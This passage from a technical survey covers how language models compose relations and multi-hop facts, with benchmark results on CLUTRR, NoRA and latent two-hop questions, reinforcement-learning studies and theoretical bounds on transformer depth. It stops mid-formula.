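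Language models contain much information about family relations, but they do not always apply the right rule. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023) describes a method in which models infer composition rules from examples and then use them to answer questions. The rules raised average accuracy on the symbolic version of CLUTRR by 11 to 16 percentage points. Rules from GPT-4 roughly doubled the accuracy of the weaker GPT-3.5 when it wrote out its steps. On the prose version, however, they did not significantly improve GPT-3.5's accuracy, because it often made other kinds of error.

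### Language models with and without hand-written rules

*Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into three stages. A language model extracts the relations from the story, a search program finds every path between the two people in the question, and either the language model or a logic program with hand-written rules composes the relations along each path.

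On stories of two to ten relations, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.6% when it wrote out its steps, 61.9% when it composed relations along the extracted paths, and 67.7% when the logic program composed them. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting scored 73.2% without the extracted paths or the logic program. At its minimal setting, it scored 28.6% without them and 65.4% with the logic program. The extra reasoning and the hand-written rules thus made up for much the same weakness.

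With the logic program, six models ranging from Llama 3 70B to GPT-5 scored surprisingly close together, between 65% and 73%. Since the program composes correctly, most of the remaining errors must come from misreading the story or from the benchmark, in which Zhang and colleagues found some wrong or incomplete answers. They also gave credit if any of a system's proposed answers was right, which favours a method that follows several paths. On StepGame, a test of spatial relations, the same logic program raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ten-relation problems from 40% to 86%.

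### A network that composes exactly

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, uses the same network to test reading and composing separately. The network is a small block of trained rules that stores one bit for each of CLUTRR's twenty relations between every ordered pair of people. In each round, it considers every pair, a and b, with every third person, k. If its rule table has an entry for the relation from a to k followed by the relation from k to b, it switches on the resulting relation between a and b. Each round can join two chains found earlier, so the maximum chain length can double each time, and four rounds are enough for a chain of ten relations. Each bit is either on or off, so small numerical errors cannot build up from one round to the next.

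The block learned its rule table from the answers to two-relation stories alone. When Mohsenvand gave it the true graphs, it learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules in all six training runs and answered all 826 test stories of five to ten relations correctly. Its only errors were on nine short stories for which CLUTRR's rules give two different answers.

Mohsenvand got the perfect score after scoring four earlier versions on the test stories and then settling on the final design. Some of those versions had learned extra, false rules, and the worst scored 6.7%. But the final rule table matches the benchmark's, which explains why the block works on long chains and makes it unlikely that the score was luck.

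For the prose version, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, read the relations and passed them to the block.

| System, trained on chains of 2–4 where trained | Input to the composing part | All test stories | Ten-relation stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone, with written steps | Text | 33% | 30% |
| Block with on/off bits | Qwen2.5's reading | 35% | 19% |
| Block that weighs Qwen2.5's confidence | Qwen2.5's reading | 57% | 51% |
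| Block with a trained reading layer | Qwen2.5's internal state | 65% | 56% |
| Block with on/off bits | True graph | 99% | 100% |

Qwen2.5 identified 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story did not relate. With on/off bits, the block treats every such error as a fact and derives further false relations from it. A more error-tolerant version gives each relation a penalty of −log p, where p is the language model's confidence in it. The answer comes from the derivation with the lowest total penalty, which is also the one whose confidences have the largest product.

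If reading errors were independent, Qwen2.5 would get all ten relations right in 0.886¹⁰, or 30%, of the longest stories. The forgiving version answered 51% of those stories correctly. Errors may cluster in certain stories, and a misreading does not always change the answer. For example, if a reader mistook Boyd for Frank's sister, Brett would still be Jim's grandfather.

Mohsenvand then trained a small layer to read relations from Qwen2.5's internal state, using only the final answers as feedback. The score rose to 65%, but the layer named at most 79% of the stated relations correctly, fewer than Qwen2.5 had. It had learned to give some relations the wrong names, which the rule table happened to turn into correct answers.

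Reading errors also harmed rule learning. The block learned 74 to 81 rules from the text, instead of 62, and its table included all the true rules in only three of six runs. The forgiving version was right only 79% of the time even on stories that Qwen2.5 read without error.

Long chains cause the block no difficulty when the sentences are easy to read. In another experiment, Mohsenvand used plain statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and asked whether one person was another's ancestor. Qwen2.5 read 24,190 of 24,192 test sentences correctly. The block trained on at most 16 statements and correctly answered every test question about collections of up to 1,000, while Qwen2.5 alone scored 44% at that size, no better than guessing. Mohsenvand also proved from the weights that every successfully trained block answers correctly at any size, as long as its input is correct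 and nobody in the family is their own ancestor.

*Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026) largely supports the same diagnosis. Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras trained a graph network on chains of two to four relations to advise small language models. The network scored 61% when given the true facts and 25% when given facts extracted by a language model. The extraction recovered about 71% of the facts in a story. At that rate, if errors are independent, all five facts in a five-relation chain would be recovered only 18% of the time.

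But the small language models could not compose well either. Giving Llama 3.2 3B the true facts instead of the story raised its own accuracy only from 16% to 19%. Reading the facts from the story becomes the main limit only once another part of the system composes them reliably.

### Checking and repairing written steps

Hybrid systems that extract all the facts before reasoning depend heavily on the quality of that extraction. Chen and Ma (*Reason Popper-ly*, 2026) instead let the language model reason in words and use rules to correct it.

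Chen and Ma learned the rules by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of positive examples and exclude a set of negative ones. The language model first wrote out solutions to two-relation stories. Steps from solutions with correct answers served as positive examples, and steps from the other solutions served as negative ones. The program Popper proposed rules, tested them against these examples, and used each failure to narrow the search. Chen and Ma then checked the resulting table of rules against CLUTRR's own and added any that were missing, so the method did not have to learn a complete table on its own.

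When the language model solves a new story, the program checks each step that combines two relations. If the result contradicts the table, the program corrects that step and discards everything after it, and the language model continues from the correction. This repeats until the program finds no more contradictions. Chen and Ma compared this repair method with the model's unaided written steps and with symbolic composition alone, in which the model only extracts facts and a program combines them.

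| Model and method | 2–3 hops | 4–5 hops | 6–7 hops | 8–10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, written steps alone | 66% | 54% | 38% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, symbolic composition alone | 78% | 72% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, repair | 78% | 75% | 66% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, written steps alone | 87% | 74% | 65% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, symbolic composition alone | 89% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
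| Claude Sonnet 4.6, repair | 90% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4, written steps alone | 89% | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4, symbolic composition alone | 93% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, repair | 93% | 85% | 80% | 75% |

GPT-5.4's unaided accuracy fell gradually as the stories got longer, much as it would if errors compounded. If it handled each relation correctly 95.5% of the time, which fits its score on the shortest stories, it would score about 81%, 74% and 66% on the three longer groups. It scored 78%, 68% and 60%, so its reliability per relation fell only slightly as the chains grew.

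Symbolic composition also loses accuracy on long chains, although the program applies its rules perfectly. A single missing fact can break the only path between two people, and longer chains have more facts that could be missing. Repair is less fragile because the language model still reasons from the story, and the program intervenes only when a step breaks a rule. On the longest chains, repair scores about 20 points higher than symbolic composition for Gemma. For Claude and GPT-5.4 the difference is about 5 points, which is within the variation between test runs.

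Some of the benefit may also come from giving the language model another try. Chen and Ma did not test having the model rewrite its steps without the rule table.

The small models' most common detected mistake was using the wrong composition rule. In GPT-5.4 and Claude, at least three-quarters of the detected mistakes involved failing to reverse a relation. For example, a story may say that Mildred is Gerald's daughter when the next step requires knowing that Gerald is Mildred's father. These counts leave out some reading errors, because a misread relation can still combine with others without breaking a rule.

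Newer models may compose far more reliably when they do not have to interpret a story. In a small test, Mohsenvand gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without tools, eight problems for each of eight standard algorithms, including graph search. Each problem had 64 items in an explicit format. The model solved 63 of the 64 problems, writing thousands of words of reasoning on the graph problems.

### When one path is not enough

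Das and colleagues object that CLUTRR tests only a narrow kind of reasoning. Every rule combines two neighbouring links into one, so a solver can pick a path between the two people in the question and keep combining links until one remains. Several of the best solvers have this procedure built in, so their high scores may be weak evidence of relational reasoning in general.

Das and colleagues responded with NoRA, a benchmark that includes problems that require more than one path. Suppose that John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. Under NoRA's rules, people with schoolmates are under age, and children under age live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary to Rome goes through John but not Eve, and without the link to Eve, John could be an adult who has moved away.

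NoRA counts the links that a proof needs but that lie on no direct path between the two people or places in the question. This example has one, the link between John and Eve. A second measure, backtrack load, divides the number of inference steps by the number of people and places involved. Folding a path always takes fewer steps than there are people and places on it, so a ratio above one means the solver must do more than a single pass.

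Das and colleagues trained networks on problems with at most six inference steps, a backtrack load of up to 1.5 and no more than two off-path links. In the version without ambiguous facts, an edge transformer scored 80% on new problems as hard as those in training and 82% on problems with more than six steps. It scored 10% when the backtrack load was higher than in training and 11% when there were at least three off-path links. EpiGNN, a graph network that had led an earlier test of spatial and temporal relations, scored at most 5% on these last two. Das and colleagues did not score R5 or NCRL, which can only follow paths, or the conditional theorem prover, which was too slow for so many rules.

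The 82% on deeper problems is less impressive than it looks, because Das and colleagues generated the problems at random and those with many steps tended to be simple in other ways. When they compared problems with similar backtrack load and ambiguity, the accuracy of one edge transformer fell from above 80% at four steps to between 20% and 60% at six. They later built a version of NoRA in which every test problem is made by joining pieces of training problems, and the networks still did poorly on off-path reasoning.

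Das and colleagues suggest that fundamentally different architectures may be needed, but the results do not establish this. An edge transformer's design does not restrict it to paths, so it may have learned a path-based method from its training data.

Das and colleagues found that o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model that stronger models have since overtaken, still failed on some problems when given the complete list of rules. It was almost perfect on problems with no off-path links, but got none of the seven-step problems with three such links right. It did slightly better on some problems with more steps, because they contained shortcuts that made them easier than their measured depth suggested.

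## Chains of facts answered without written steps

A CLUTRR story contains every relation needed to answer its question. Other tests ask questions whose facts the model has to recall from its training, and many of these tests require it to answer without writing anything first. Answering "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?" takes two hops, from Hamlet to Denmark and from Denmark to Copenhagen. Researchers call Denmark, which the question never names, the bridge entity.

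In 2022, Press and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. The models repeatedly failed the combined questions even when they could answer each half separately. The researchers called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures the gap as the proportion of examples where a model gets both single steps right but the combination wrong, and finds that it persists in newer models.

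Small models can answer two questions correctly on their own and still fail when the questions are combined. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. Together, the models answered 119 of the 120 single questions correctly, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly. When they failed, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark", instead of the final one. In a multilingual test reported in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed up to 18% of two-hop questions despite answering both halves correctly.

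### Ruling out shortcuts

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the bridge fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it doesn't need the year, or it may guess a frequent host. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped every question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, success varied greatly with the type of entity, even when the models knew the individual facts.

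Invented facts rule out shortcuts more firmly, because they cannot have appeared in a model's earlier training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models could not combine two invented facts learned separately. They could succeed when one of the facts was real, or when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or prompt. Success with one real fact is good evidence that language models can combine facts without written steps, since nobody had published the combination.

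*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure with 100,000 invented people. For a held-out group, models almost always failed to give the birthday of a person's friend, even when they could separately name the friend and give the friend's birthday. Facts learned in isolation seem particularly hard to chain. Real facts appear in many contexts, which may be why models combine them more easily.

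### Two lookups in one pass

When a model answers "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?" without written steps, its early layers have to turn "Hamlet's country" into an internal representation of Denmark, and later layers have to use that representation to retrieve the capital. Each layer runs only once, so if the link from Denmark to Copenhagen is stored in an early layer and the representation of Denmark forms only in a later one, the model can't use the link. The same model can easily answer "What is the capital of Denmark?" because Denmark is in the input from the start.

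Biran and colleagues proposed this account in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), studies of models' internal states show that higher layers often fail to use the bridge entity even when lower layers have retrieved it correctly.

However, timing cannot be the only problem. The experiments with invented facts included an attempt to force first-hop facts into earlier layers and second-hop facts into later ones. The models still failed to connect the two facts, even though they were then stored in the right order.

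### How data and layers grow with the number of hops

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. They invented 500 people, in five groups of 100, and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". Each relation links a person to someone in the next group, so a chain can run for up to four hops. They trained the model on every fact and on a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", each with a one-word answer. They then tested it on questions left out of the sample.

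Yao and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 two-hop questions, and it answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. When trained on 20,000 questions of three or four hops, it scored below 3%. They then increased the training data until accuracy passed 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | Needed after practice on shorter chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
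| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100,000 |

These are the smallest amounts tried that worked, and Yao and colleagues tried nothing below 20,000 for two hops. Each extra hop multiplies the data needed by ten but the number of possible questions by twenty, so the share of questions needed for training shrinks.

The number of possible combinations accounts for most of the extra training data needed. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples, although it still had to link four facts. Training on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones, cut the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start gave only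 modest gains. Larger networks, with up to 770 million parameters, needed more data with each added hop in much the same way.

Since the network always trained on questions of the depth it was tested on, these are results about systematicity, not productivity.

Yao and colleagues also examined how the network found its answers. They copied the internal state of one layer while the network processed one question, and inserted it into the same layer while the network processed another. If the two questions differed in only one bridge entity, a drop in the probability of the right answer showed that the layer relied on that entity. The first bridge entity mattered most in the first layer, the second in the second and third layers, and later ones in higher layers. The network was performing the lookups one after another, from lower layers to higher ones.

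Longer chains should therefore need more layers. In a smaller version of the task, the shallowest networks to exceed 90% accuracy had three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. Three-layer networks scored 38% on four-hop questions, even with enough data for a 12-layer network to learn the task. Yao and colleagues prove that, under a restriction on attention, the number of layers must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops. But for a network this wide, their bound doesn't require a second layer until the chain exceeds about a million hops, so the evidence for one extra layer per hop is experimental.

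### Frontier models in 2026

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 1 January 2026) tests large commercial models on questions that combine real facts. Most of the questions link the facts with a number, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Texts about Tesla rarely mention radon, so a model is unlikely to reach the answer by associating the two. Guessing the most common answer scores below 5%.

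Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. These are raw scores, so some of the errors may come from facts the model didn't know. Gemini's scores are less certain because Google provides no way to turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but could not fully rule out hidden reasoning.

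Gemini and Opus were scored on prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as filler. Without filler, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Filler gives the model more positions to work at in parallel, which may improve its chances of retrieving each fact. It adds no layers, so it doesn't allow a longer sequence of dependent steps.

Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the facts for each hop as tables in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question and over 75% of four-hop questions correctly. When it had to recall the facts, it did worse than Opus 4 even on two-hop questions. The same layers can therefore follow a longer chain when they don't have to recall the facts. Recall is also difficult when the facts don't form a chain. Models were better at adding several independently recalled numbers than at following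 a chain with as many hops, but the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

Newer models can answer longer chains. In September 2026, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 new questions, and checked that neither used any reasoning tokens. Four of the questions are increasingly difficult versions of the same chain. In the easiest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The harder versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it, so the model has to identify the city first.

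| Where the question starts | Lookups | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital downstream on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The most informative step is the last, which adds Einstein's birthplace to the chain and cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. Astra is very unlikely to have lacked such a well-known fact, so the drop suggests that it was running out of serial steps. But this result comes from a single chain, which Subramani ran 20 to 50 times per version. Surnames also have few plausible lengths, so lucky guesses are easier than in Greenblatt's test. Subramani describes the test as unsystematic and puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are rare, compared with two to three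 for Sol.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, also from September 2026, reports that Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions on a separate lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, again without reasoning tokens.

Subramani suggests that Astra may benefit from running the same layers more than once. This would fit the account in which the second lookup comes too late, because the model could access a fact stored in an early layer again after finding the bridge. But Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, treats the repeated layers as a rumour, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. Nobody has published a comparison of Astra with and without the repetition.

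### Checking the facts first

A model that answers a single question correctly may have been lucky, and may not recall the same fact when a longer question needs it. In *Composition Collapse*, published in May 2026, Yu, Xing and colleagues tried to remove such cases with two checks, called gates. A model passes the first gate if it gives each fact consistently and correctly when the question is reworded. It passes the second if it also answers every sub-question correctly in isolation. A wrong answer to the full question counts as a failure of composition only if the model has passed both gates. The first gate removed roughly 15% to 45% of the cases that the second alone would have admitted.

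The benchmark has 390 questions built from 79 dated historical facts. Some ask the model to put events in order, and others ask which event came after a given one or fell within a period. Depth here means the number of facts to combine, so the model can look up the eight dates in a depth-8 question independently, unlike the facts in an eight-hop chain. Yu and colleagues also grouped questions with seven facts under depth 4, nine under depth 6, and eleven under depth 8.

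The study tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Models with only basic training on text passed the gates too rarely to score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which passed most often, failed 12% of its admitted questions at depth 2, 70% at depth 4, 79% at depth 6 and 81% at depth 8. Models that knew the facts about equally well still differed in how well they combined them. Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 both gave about 88% of the single facts reliably, but at depth 2 Qwen3-8B failed none of its admitted questions while DeepHermes-3 failed 47%.

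The figures for depth 8 rest on only 37 questions that passed the gates for Qwen2.5, 15 for DeepHermes and 11 for Qwen3. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether Qwen3 failed ten or all of its 11 questions.

The type of question mattered as much as the number of facts. At depth 4, Qwen3 failed 38.5% of questions about which event came after another and 92.9% of those that required a complete ordering. A complete ordering is harder than picking out a single event because one misplaced event makes it wrong. Structure also matters in the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* reports that models learn shallow, balanced expressions before deep, unbalanced ones. At the same depth, they still struggle with expressions that have most of the computation on the right-hand side.

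The standard prompt in *Composition Collapse* asked for one to four sentences of reasoning, so the models did write some steps. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3 write up to 16,000 tokens before answering, it corrected 23 of the 32 failures that they could compare directly. Its failure rate then showed no rise with depth, at 29% for depth 4, 19% for depth 6 and 23% for depth 8. It failed only 4% of the orderings, but still failed 53% of the questions about which event came after another.

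Some of these failures may reflect flaws in the benchmark. One published example asks which of four events happened after the signing of the Magna Carta, but two of them did (the Black Death and the invention of the printing press). In a companion test, a model named Yuri Gagarin's flight as something that happened between Sputnik 1 and the moon landing, which is correct, but the answer key listed the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another language model marked the answers. In a sample chosen to include many doubtful cases, it accepted only 56% of the answers that a human checker judged correct. The true failure rates are probably lower than the reported ones, by an unknown amount.

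Yu and colleagues also supplied invented facts in the prompt, and report that Qwen2.5 still failed 89% of the admitted questions. They conclude that the difficulty lies in combining facts rather than recalling them. However, this part of the study can't support that conclusion because its figures are inconsistent. They report that the model correctly answered 32 of 33 questions about positions from west to east, but also that it failed 11 of the 12 of those questions that passed the check.

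### Practice at one depth

Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers. The table gives the failure rates.

| Depths in training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| 2 and 4 | 4% | 25% | 60% | 74% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 4% | 24% | 52% | 77% |
| 2, 4 and 6, longer training and a larger adapter | 0% | 9% | 28% | 72% |
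| 2, 4, 6 and 8, longer training and a larger adapter | 0% | 8% | 21% | 36% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that training coverage sets the limit. But the training sets contain 120, 210 and 300 questions, exactly the numbers of benchmark questions at the depths concerned. The model therefore appears to have trained on many of its test questions, and part of the improvement at those depths may come from memorised answers. The results at greater depths don't have this problem, and they show weak but real transfer, at least from depths 2 and 4 to depth 6.

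The training method made a large difference. With the same questions at depths 2 and 4, a model trained to imitate written solutions failed 77% of the time at depth 4, slightly more often than with no training. Reinforcement learning reduced the failure rate at depth 4 to 25%.

### Reinforcement learning on composed functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about transfer to greater depths. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned what each function does. It then practised by reinforcement learning on problems that nest two functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), without seeing the definitions again. The test problems nested up to six functions that had not appeared in this practice.

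Accuracy on three nested functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. Practice on single functions, by contrast, raised accuracy on those functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on two nested functions and near zero on three or more. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same asymmetry: practice on composed tasks also improves the single skills, while practice on single skills may not be enough for composition.

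Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems gave 15% accuracy at depth 2 and at most 2.6% at depth 3, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on strings also helped with the Countdown puzzle, where a model that knew the basic operations but had never practised combining them reached 35% accuracy at depth 3.

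The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. In both, the benefit shrinks with distance from the training data. Yuan and colleagues gained about 25 percentage points one level beyond the training depth and 14 points two levels beyond. Yu and colleagues gained 20 points when going from four facts to six, and 7 points when going to eight.

The tasks differ in ways that should favour transfer with functions. The Llama model writes out its reasoning, so it can record the string after each function before applying the next, and a third function only repeats a routine it has already practised. Four sentences leave little room for such a routine on a question with eight dates. Even so, the function task isn't solved. An accuracy of 64% on two functions corresponds to 80% per function. At a constant error rate, that would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four, but the actual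 scores are far lower.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to compose or only extend it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of arithmetic sub-problems, carrying each result forward. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts produced large gains if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, and none otherwise. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, likewise found that fine-tuning installs the ability and that reinforcement learning maintains it without adding depth. In their program-writing task, a handful of examples that no shortcut could solve was enough, while ten times as many that allowed shortcuts achieved nothing.

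One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward. Yuan and colleagues began with combinations of two functions, which their model could already sometimes handle. A model that has never combined anything may almost never complete a chain of three to five parts.

The gains extend beyond invented functions. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Models of four sizes were trained on these pairs, with written reasoning, and tested on chains of three problems. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original, separate problems. The 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

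## Composing functions in a fixed number of layers

The experiments on chains of facts suggest that a network needs more layers to follow a longer chain in one forward pass. Since 2024, theorists have proved limits on how well transformers can compose functions, whatever their weights. In these theorems, the prompt contains all the facts, so the model does not need to recall them.

### One layer and two functions

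Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt in three parts. The first part contains statements such as "the mother of John is Helen", which define a function g from people to their mothers. The second contains statements such as "Helen is a doctor", which define a function f from people to professions. The third is a question about the profession of John's mother, which is f(g(John)). Each function covers n items.

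The network has a single layer of attention, divided into H heads that work side by side. At each position, a head gathers information from the rest of the prompt into d numbers, and each number has p bits of precision. Peng and colleagues proved that no such layer can answer all these questions correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

The left-hand side is the amount of information about f that can reach the question in one layer, and the right-hand side is the number of bits needed to write down f completely.

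The proof uses a three-player game. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows the question, x. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier one message, but they cannot talk to each other. Xavier must then work out f(g(x)). Grace's message can be as long as she likes, so she sends g(x), which here is "Helen". Faye doesn't know g(x), so her message has to let Xavier look up the profession of anyone on the list.

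Suppose there are four items. A function f assigns one of four values to each, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible functions, and Faye needs 8 bits to tell Xavier which one she has. If she sends only 7 bits, she has 128 messages for 256 functions, so at least two functions lead to the same message. Those two functions differ on some item, and if g(x) is that item, Xavier can't tell which answer is right. With n items there are nⁿ functions, and Faye needs n log₂ n bits.

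In an attention layer, the question corresponds to Xavier. Each head divides a weighted sum of all the tokens' contributions by the sum of the weights. For each head, Faye could add up the part of both sums that comes from the statements about f and send Xavier the totals, which are d numbers for the weighted sum and one for the sum of the weights. With H heads and p bits per number, her message is H(d + 1)p bits long. Xavier could combine it with the other parts of the sums to reproduce the layer's output exactly. If H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n, the layer can't always be right, because the game can't always be won with so few bits.

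The inequality gives the size of problem at which the bound starts to apply. The table assumes 16 bits per number.

| Heads (H) | Numbers per head (d) | Faye's message | Bound applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 2,112 bits | 263 items |
| 12 | 64 | 12,480 bits | 1,218 items |
| 96 | 128 | 198,144 bits | about 14,350 items |

The second row has the dimensions of one layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, and the third has those of one layer of GPT-3. Just above the threshold, the minimum error rate guaranteed by the theorem is close to zero. If Faye's message falls R bits short of n log₂ n, the layer must get at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of questions wrong. For the layer in the second row, this minimum is 14% at 2,000 items and 30% at 10,000. The guaranteed rate never exceeds one third. The calculation also assumes that f is random, because Faye could describe some functions in very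 few bits, such as one that makes everyone on the list a doctor.

The layer fails because the second lookup depends on the first. When attention begins, the position of the word "John" contains only John, so it can find the statement about John's mother but not yet the one about Helen. A second layer solves the problem because it can start from Helen. Peng and colleagues point out that one layer can have the same trouble with a single function. If a prompt lists many birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", the last token doesn't contain Einstein's name, so it can't select the right statement.

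### Eight hops in five layers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that five layers are enough for a transformer to follow eight hops when the whole chain is in the prompt. It would need at least eight layers if each extra layer added only one more lookup. In their task, each hop starts at a letter in a string, goes back to the previous occurrence of that letter, and moves one place to the right. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop starts at the final a. The previous a is followed by b, so the first hop leads to that b. The b before that one is followed by c, so the second hop leads to c.

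Suppose that eight hops lead from position A to B, then to C, and so on up to I. The network works as follows.

| Layer | What every position does | Where A's pointer leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the letter just before it | – |
| 2 | Uses these copies to find where one hop leads | B (1 hop) |
| 3 | Copies the pointer from the position it points to | C (2 hops) |
| 4 | Does the same again | E (4 hops) |
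| 5 | Does the same again | I (8 hops) |

In layer 3, A copies B's pointer to C, while C copies D's pointer to E. C's pointer now spans two hops, so when A copies it in layer 4, A points to E. In the same layer, E's pointer reaches I, so one more copy points A to I.

Following k hops takes ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, so a chain of 1,000 hops needs 11. The method is fast because every position extends its pointer at the same time, including positions that are not on the chain. Mohsenvand's network for family relations uses the same kind of doubling.

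Transformers can learn this method through ordinary training. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on chains of up to 16 hops, in strings of 100 letters. Networks with four layers could handle 4 hops, five layers 8, and six layers 16, as the formula predicts. The networks' attention patterns closely matched the pointers in the proof.

Yao and colleagues' networks, by contrast, needed one more layer for each extra hop, probably because of where the facts were. Doubling requires a position for every link, so that the network can join all the links at once. Yao and colleagues' questions named only the first person. The remaining links were in the weights, where the network could look up each one only after finding the person before it. This may also help explain why Claude Opus 4.5 followed longer chains in Greenblatt's test when the prompt contained the facts.

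Sanford and colleagues also argue that no transformer of moderate width can do much better than doubling, but their argument depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing, the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. It concerns many machines that exchange messages in rounds, each with room for only a small part of the input. The input describes N points, and the machines must determine whether these are joined in one ring or in two rings of half the size. Every point has two neighbours in both cases, so no machine can distinguish them from its own part alone. Under the conjecture, the number of rounds needed grows at least in proportion to log N.

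The machines can simulate each layer of a transformer in a constant number of rounds. Sanford and colleagues encoded the rings as a string of letters, so that k hops through the string move k/2 steps around a ring. The walk ends where it began if there are two rings of k/2 points, and on the opposite side if there is one ring of k points. If a transformer could follow k hops in far fewer than log k layers, the machines could therefore use it to distinguish the two cases in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows, which would refute the conjecture.

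### A bound for several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit on multi-layer transformers that doesn't depend on a conjecture. It applies to decoders, the type of transformer used in nearly all current language models, in which each position can attend only to earlier text.

Their task resembles a train journey. The prompt contains a timetable for each leg, which gives the next station for every combination of current station and platform. The timetable for the last leg comes first, and the one for the first leg comes near the end. After all the timetables, the prompt lists the platforms that the traveller will use.

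This order prevents doubling. To join two legs in advance, a position inside a timetable would need information about which platform the traveller will use, which comes later in the text. It could instead store a result for every possible platform, but the number of possibilities multiplies with each leg. In an encoder, every position can attend to the whole prompt, so it can complete L legs in a number of layers proportional to log L.

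Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with L layers cannot complete L legs if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

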